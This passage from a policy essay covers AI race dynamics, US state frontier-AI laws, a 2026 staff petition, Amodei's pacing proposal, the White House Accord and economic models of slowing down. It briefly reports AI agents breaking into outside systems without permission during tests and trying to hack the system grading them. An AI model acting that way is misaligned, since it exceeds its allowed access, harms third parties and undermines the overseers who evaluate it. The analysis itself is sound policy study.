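|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

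The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. The danger of racing doesn't change the game in this version, because lowering the last column from 2 to 1 still leaves each country better off racing whatever the other does. Doubt about the prize changes it, helped by the benefits of cooperation. But a country that races alone would surely run some of the same dangers, so the second column should fall as well. By leaving it unchanged, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have understated their own case.

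Even in the last row, a country does better by racing if its rival is certain to race, since 1 is higher than 0. They decline to say what the country should do then, partly because human extinction might be worse than domination by a rival, a possibility the numbers don't reflect. They argue that no rival is certain to race, because each side's choice affects the other's.

Whether China is racing is therefore a question of fact. In 2025 the two philosophers thought states were not racing to AGI. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers moved freely between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. Since then, the Chinese draft controls and the new American chip curbs have made exchange look less open, though Chinese companies were still releasing strong open-weight models in December 2026.

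A big lead lets American companies slow down safely, but it could also provoke China to attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or attack the American AI effort before it was too late.

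Lifland proposes that the United States test China's intentions by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to to avoid losing. Amodei rejects the pause. With a lead of three to seven months, negotiators would have to work quickly. After the same two governments agreed to set up a hotline, two months passed before a second meeting, and by then neither had said publicly who would answer it.

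## The contest over American laws on frontier AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a United States Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. Congress did not create the agency. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that did not require a licence, shortly before the state legislature passed it.

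### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power, and to expensive adaptations of them. The text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of a database of AI laws. A developer would have had to:

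- protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check, all before training began;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million, and keep it off the market if that risk was unreasonable;
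- hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop.

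To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similar models. A firm that was less careful than its rivals would therefore have run a legal risk. The comparison would have given less protection if all the firms had lowered their standards.

OpenAI (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that the rules should be federal because of national security and competition with China, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also sent him their concerns, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told him the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Several Democratic members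 of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

The bill's supporters included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it, although it could have covered xAI's models. Senator Wiener said the bill asked laboratories to carry out safety evaluations they had already publicly promised (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

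If that was right, the companies were objecting to a legal duty to do what they said they would do anyway. They had a commercial reason to object, because a firm can revise a voluntary promise when a rival catches up, as both OpenAI and Anthropic later did, but cannot revise a statute.

Anthropic (2024) took a middle position. Legislators had made many of the amendments it asked for, including dropping a planned regulator and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before anybody had been hurt.

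Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

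His first objection would justify a broader law. But exactly a year later he signed a law that used the same 10²⁶ threshold and applied most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. The biggest change was in how much the state required of those companies, which suggests that the requirements had mattered more to him than which models the law covered.

### What survived in three states

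California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

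SB 53 lets companies decide what their safety frameworks promise. In 2024 Anthropic warned against requiring only disclosure, because companies could then "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. A year later it endorsed SB 53, praising it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. SB 53 goes slightly beyond disclosure, since the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

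The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final votes, lists what legislators had given up to satisfy opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million. Companies would no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, and three more wanted further changes.

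Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident that companies must report. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers stolen model weights or a loss of control only if somebody is injured or killed. It also covers catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the best-known AI accident of the year, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

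New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it took effect. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. An earlier draft had required outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law.

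New York did add a permanent regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to register with a new office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to share the office's costs. The office can write further rules. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026, when Governor Hochul said the state might also require a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 would have required a kill switch two years earlier. In November, the office opened registration and the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes reported.

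Illinois brought back the audits with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report.

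| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Bars unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

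All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In New York and Illinois only the state can sue over a violation, so a victim could not use those two laws to claim damages.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill while industry associations fought it, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. This was a large change from 2024, when the company rejected state rules on frontier models. Legislators addressed concerns from Anthropic and others with amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

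The companies' record in New York is disputed. 張 (2026) writes in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year and came out in favour a month after the governor signed it. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass it. The article offers no documents to support its claim, and Amodei has an interest in his version. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic had pressed for a weaker version of SB 1047 and then given it qualified support.

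### What a million-dollar fine can do

New York and Illinois set fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeated one. At its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in 23 minutes. A company just above the laws' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would take in enough to cover the first fine in about 17 hours.

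A fine deters a company if it exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. Publishing a framework costs a large developer very little, so even a small fine may be enough, especially since shareholders could also sue over a false statement about safety. Following the framework can cost far more. If it requires a developer to postpone a release, each day of delay could cost a company growing as fast as Anthropic roughly $100 million, based on the earlier estimate of $3 billion for a month's delay. The fine for releasing the model anyway would be about a hundredth of the cost of one day's delay.

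The penalties in SB 1047 were larger, but they would have changed this calculation less than critics and supporters implied. If a model took $1 billion of computing power to train, the first fine could reach $100 million, about as much as one day's delay would cost the company. A court order keeping the model off the market was a stronger threat, because a company cannot treat that as a business expense.

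Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, for example by writing "we aim to" instead of "we will". In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause. The company gave other reasons for the change, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law influenced it.

### Federal rules and the attempts to override the states

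Opponents of state AI laws have tried to get the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so a president's order cannot do it alone. By November 4, 2026, Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to 張.

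A national standard would spare companies from following many sets of rules, and a developer could not escape it by moving to another state. But a company that supports federal rules while opposing state ones can go years without facing any rules, even if it sincerely wants federal ones. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that it feared Congress would not act in time, and more than two years later Congress had not acted.

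Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 would go further than the state laws, though none had become federal law by early November.

Amodei's proposal came in June 2026, in the essay where he compared politicians to Treebeard. He wants an outside body to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The testers could be officials or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay.

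In 2024 Anthropic's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it let the state step in before any harm occurred, which blocking a release also does. Amodei explains the change by saying that nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. His 2024 letter supports this explanation, because he wrote in it that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. He proposed them just under two years later. But the delay also meant that Anthropic grew into one of the world's most valuable companies without such rules.

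The White House announced its own plan in August to vet frontier models before wide release. Until then the government had intervened case by case, as with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Vetting every developer's models would address the race directly, because no firm could get to market sooner by skipping the tests. It would also give officials a way to punish a company they disliked. The defence department had blacklisted Anthropic months before the announcement. Amodei asks for safeguards against "political favoritism" in any such system.

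In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the idea, but in mid-August Siegler described both it and the White House plan as still "in the works". A standards body could recruit engineers more easily than a government office. However, the developers with the weakest safeguards could stay out if membership were voluntary, and the body would be open to regulatory capture if its members funded it and chose its tests.

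In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a moratorium on building new AI data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Congress has not enacted one. A moratorium would restrict the whole industry's supply of computing power and apply to every American developer at once, so none would lose ground to another by complying. But developers could keep training on the chips they already have, which would favour the companies with the most chips, and the moratorium would not cover foreign data centres.

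### Money for elections

Investors and developers have also spent heavily to influence who gets elected to write these laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single national standard in place of state laws, began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had put $65 million into its own committees focused on state elections. The same month, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

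By those figures, the committees that want lighter rules had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave. Anthropic's gift was 20 times the highest fine for a first violation under any of the three state laws.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was therefore helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI said it supported. He gave the money personally, and his politics do not bind the company. But a legislator considering a stricter bill will probably give more weight to a well-funded opponent than to a company's statement of support.

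### Binding rivals and shutting out newcomers

When a developer asks for regulation, critics accuse it of wanting to burden its rivals or to keep new companies out.

There is some truth in the claim that AI developers support regulation to raise their competitors' costs. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that some companies had no safety protocol and others were vague about theirs, and it wanted the law to require what it already did. Such a law costs companies with weaker protocols more. But OpenAI and Google had protocols similar to Anthropic's by then, so SB 1047 would have burdened their less careful competitors too, and neither supported it. Developers became more supportive after legislators removed the bar on risky releases and most of the financial penalty. This fits better with developers wanting to limit their own costs than with a plan to burden competitors.

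A developer in a race also has an honest reason to want its rivals bound, so the better test of its sincerity is again whether it backs a rule that would hurt it more than them. Amodei's proposal would let the government block the most dangerous models. Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the world in June 2026, so it could easily have been the first company to have a release blocked. The proposal is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's support for SB 53, which required little that the company wasn't already doing. By contrast, according to 張, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta at a New York City Council hearing in October would not commit to automatically stopping the release of a model that had failed independent safety tests.

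The accusation that regulation is meant to keep out newcomers fits the state laws poorly. A start-up that builds an application on somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53, and one that trains its own frontier model but earns less than $500 million has only light ones. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, points out that start-ups dispute whether the revenue threshold spares them in practice. A start-up might have to answer a large customer's questions about safety even where the law doesn't require it to. But legislators raised the threshold fivefold while considering the bill, whereas a company hoping to exclude small competitors would want a lower one.

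The revenue threshold may exempt too much. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has no products to sell, so it could train an extremely powerful model without having any revenue. It would then not have to publish a safety framework in California or New York. Amodei's proposal would close this gap by basing the threshold on computing power alone, but it would also require a new laboratory to pass the same tests as Anthropic before it had any revenue to pay for them.

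## The 2026 call to slow down and the White House Accord

None of the three state laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models. In the summer of 2026, people inside the companies began to ask for such a limit, or for a way to impose one later. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause development. In September, the heads of rival companies endorsed a plan to slow down. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, an AI safety agreement that does nothing to slow development.

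### The July incident and the staff petition

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to attack an outside company. The damage was small, but the agents' behavior as a group alarmed Amodei. He describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its own members for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He believes that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

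Other developers had similar accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. Haste might explain the accidents at all three companies, but they also build and test agents in similar ways, so a single developer with no competitors could have had the same accident. The incidents are better evidence that the technology is dangerous than that competition made it dangerous.

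On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, Fortune (2026) reported, and the number soon passed 1,300. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Willison noted that Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence also signed.

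The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to hold back alone. Mowshowitz endorsed the petition in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed it.

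The petition describes a collective action problem, and its signatories know how their companies make decisions. But signing committed them to little, because they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and nothing would change until governments had developed the tools and chosen to use them. Some signatories, Amodei above all, could have slowed their own companies without new tools. Axios described their consensus as a belief that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

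The government's first responses differed. On August 4, Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress from New Jersey, supported the petition in *STATEMENT* and asked for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The same day, the White House went over its plan for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, it did not intend to publish the plan, so only a select group of companies would know the details. Secrecy might make the tests harder to game, but it also prevents a developer outside the group from knowing what its rivals have agreed to, which it would need to know before holding back itself.

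### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue.

He thinks pacing would have achieved little in 2023 because the models were too weak to show researchers much dangerous behaviour. He calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. That is a good reason to think a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, but next year's models will probably teach researchers even more. His case for slowing down now therefore also depends on his forecast that a group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

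His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors, from an organisation such as METR, continuing access like that of employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
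2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to agree on such things.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would keep export controls on China in the meantime.

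Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. This order of steps makes sense for firms that don't trust one another. In the earlier example of three firms, firm C gained 3 points a month by dropping its safeguards and lost 9 a month once A and B found out and responded. C would end the year 12 points ahead if they took ten months to react, but 96 points behind if an evaluator inside C alerted them within a month.

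This works only if evaluators are in every company and may tell someone outside it what they find. If Anthropic is the only company to admit them, its rivals can see whether it is keeping its word, but it can't see whether they are keeping theirs. Going first is still useful in a stag hunt, since the others may be waiting for a sign that somebody will cooperate. It changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival does better by racing even when it is certain Anthropic will hold back.

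Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf's objection applies because bank supervisors have legal authority. An evaluator invited by the company may hesitate to report something that would end the invitation, and a company under pressure could reduce the evaluator's access. These risks give Amodei a practical reason to want governments to make the arrangement compulsory, even for Anthropic.

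### Endorsements and a challenge

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued four developers, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The endorsements show that the chief executives of four rival developers were willing to publicly support the same plan. The endorsements are poor evidence of what any of the four would do, because three of them had promised nothing. A week after the essay, Anthropic itself was reportedly considering a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

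David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. They had already argued in the petition that a company that slows alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. But OpenAI's experience with Astra partly supports Sacks. OpenAI paused much of its work on the model in August while its rivals remained free to continue, and Astra still sold well when it came out. A developer near the front can evidently withstand a delay of a few weeks. The claim that nobody can slow down alone is more plausible for a delay as long as the "extra year or two" that Amodei would like.

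Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. His warning is hard to dismiss as marketing because he criticised the company as he left it. His resignation doesn't settle whether he was right about Anthropic's conduct, but it shows that at least one insider found the company's approach inadequate.

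### What the six companies signed

On September 28, OpenAI halted the launch of a new model because of safety concerns. Altman said on television the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." The same day in Washington, Trump promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails" on AI. He said he would never hold back a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. He then met the companies' leaders at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology.

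Trump published the Accord that evening. It is two pages long, and one page is for signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the Accord's title means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term that day. The commitments are also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

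A company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any tendency to break into other systems;
- an internal team, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as "empowered", to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
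- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The Accord leaves open turning the four layers into law "over time", but it creates no legal duty and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", said he would name somebody to oversee it, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

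Rugaber and colleagues note that some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised to. The outside auditor could make a real difference at a company with a small safety staff, if the auditor is competent and the company cooperates. The board committee is harder to rely on because at Meta, SpaceXAI and Google's parent, founders hold most of the votes and can choose the directors. A committee there can be independent of the managers and still depend on the person who runs the company.

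Supporters of the Accord see its flexibility as an advantage. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said the Accord was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

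Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions at the public's expense. He is objecting to an externality. An internal audit helps a company find out whether its controls work, which it already wants to know because a model that attacks a customer or another firm will cost it money. An audit does less about a risk that the company has measured correctly and accepted because most of the harm would fall on other people.

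### The Accord beside Amodei's plan

Amodei later compared the Accord to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators, writing that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." The main similarity is that both bring in outsiders.

| Amodei's plan, September 12 | The Accord, September 29 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with continuing access like that of employees | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
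| They check safety commitments and report incidents | They assess the company's controls and report to a committee of its board |
| They help to assess training methods as well as finished models | The company monitors its own models during training and deployment |
| Governments require every frontier developer to take part | Voluntary, though laws may follow |
| Common safety standards for companies in democracies | Regular meetings of six American companies to set standards |
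| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | None |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | None |

The largest difference between the call to slow down and the Accord is that the Accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development, which made it easier to sign. A limit might have cut demand for Nvidia's chips, and it would have contradicted what Trump had promised the same day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

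Who the auditor reports to matters almost as much. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer has skipped half of its promised tests. Under the Accord, the auditor tells the developer's own board. The other five companies find out only if somebody chooses to tell them at one of their meetings, so the audit gives them no firmer basis for holding back. A shared auditor, or a rule that auditors must tell the group when a member breaks its commitments, would have made the audits useful for pacing.

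Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories. Sutskever had signed the staff petition, but his company, Safe Superintelligence, did not sign either. No Chinese developer took part. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump told reporters that he did not want to cooperate too much, "because we're leading".

He described the contest with China as one with a winner, a loser and no second place. A government that sees AI this way has little reason to build the tools the petitioners asked for, since it would expect to use them against its own side. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that outside the companies, a public campaign called Team Human was by then demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

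Amodei signed the Accord 17 days after asking for limits on speed, though it contained none. He said at the meeting that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely", and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". He may have judged that audits at six companies were worth having even if he got nothing else. Refusing could also have hurt Anthropic. The defence department had blacklisted the company in February, and the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend a model in June.

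### From evaluators to legislation

Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, and he describes their access as like that of employees. The Accord requires the other five signatories to have only an auditor or evaluator, and they can decide how much to show that person. An auditor who reads prepared documents once a year would satisfy the third layer, but an evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal messages could notice a decision to shorten a test while there was still time to object.

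On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. The table compares each one with what American developers already had to do, or had chosen to do, by then.

| Principle | Nearest existing rule or practice |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Required of large developers in California; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
| Testing and auditing | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028; voluntary audits under the Accord |
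| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary at Anthropic |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | No legal limit |
| Pacing the frontier | Voluntary delays at OpenAI and Anthropic |

The first two principles extend laws that states have already passed. The last three would apply to work inside the laboratory before there is a product to test, a stage at which existing laws require little. California, for instance, accepts confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally. If AI is speeding up its own development, most of the acceleration comes from that internal use, and a rule that applies only at release would come too late to slow it.

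Amodei calls the proposal an early outline. He presented it alongside voluntary measures at Anthropic, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

### Why the companies asked to slow down

The suspicion that developers were trying to head off stricter rules fits the Accord better than the petition or the essays. In September, public unease was growing and New York's law was a few months from taking effect. A signed promise to submit to audits gives a company something to show legislators. Trump also said that the executives had agreed to reduce opposition to data centres by giving more money to local schools or lowering energy costs, which suggests that everyone involved was thinking about public opinion. At the New York City hearing in October, four signatories refused to promise automatic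 stops, which also supports the suspicion.

But Trump had ruled out federal guardrails before anyone signed, so the companies had no strict national rule to avoid. A wish to avoid regulation also doesn't explain why Amodei proposed more of it two months later. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for companies that have not backed any binding version of the four layers.

Simple arithmetic gives some support to Karpf's objection that a slowdown protects whoever is winning. If a follower is three months of work behind the leader and everyone drops to half speed, that work takes six months, so the leader has the best product for twice as long. A uniform speed limit therefore favours the leader, at least until customers decide that the older model is good enough.

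It is less clear that Anthropic was the leader. When Amodei published his first essay, Astra had been out nine days and was about to overtake Claude Fable in business spending, so a limit imposed that week might have protected OpenAI. Musk also endorsed the plan, although his company's models were not among the strongest. A follower might support a slowdown to catch up while the leader waits, but then it would want a ceiling on capability more than a limit on everyone's speed. The endorsements came too quickly for anyone to have settled whether they were supporting a ceiling or a speed limit.

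Amodei's fourth principle is the best evidence that he means what he says. Anthropic had told investors in October that it would lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement. A month later Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a law to prevent the full version of it. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen something less important to its plans. The request fits a company that feels trapped and wants a limit that also binds its competitors because it is unwilling to accept one alone. How much Anthropic would give up depends on where legislators set the limit. If they set it just above what Anthropic expects to reach, the company would give up very little.

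## Whether rivals would keep to a slower pace

Until proposals like Amodei's become law, any slowdown is voluntary, and developers could speed up again at any time. Two economics papers from autumn 2026 examine what developers would do. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would both choose to slow down. Gan estimates how much more a rule binding every laboratory would achieve.

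### When two firms would both hold back

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A year of racing adds one unit to a firm's capability. Safety, which covers alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when at least one firm's capability is above the safety level, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, can rise as the gap between capability and safety widens.

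A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of capability it gains and shrinks at rate β for each unit its rival gains. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20 and *g* is 0.5, and the firms start level with each other and with safety.

1. If both race, their profits grow by α − β, or 10% a year, but they risk disaster.
2. If both only keep up with safety, their profits grow by *g*(α − β), or 5% a year, without that risk.
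3. Pacing therefore costs them (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 5% of growth a year. A 5% yearly risk of losing everything reduces the value of future profits by just as much, so pacing pays at least as well as racing if the hazard rate is 5% a year or more.

If the hazard rises during the race, the formula uses an "effective" rate, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.

A firm gives up this little by pacing only if its rival slows down too. The firm in front can reduce the danger by itself, because the danger comes from its own capability outrunning safety. But if its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 15% a year, by slowing down. Between 5% and 15%, a firm will therefore do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is pacing or racing.

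The table applies their formulas to this example, with a constant hazard rate and future profits discounted at 15% a year. Values are in years of current profit.

| Hazard rate above the safety level | Both race | Both pace | What can last | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 14.3 | 10 | Only racing | None |
| 6% a year | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing | About 1 year |
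| 10% a year | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing | About 5.8 years |
| 20% a year | 4.0 | 10 | Only pacing | Any length |

The middle two rows are stag hunts. Both firms prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. But trying may not cost much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns only about 1.5% less profit than if it had raced from the start.

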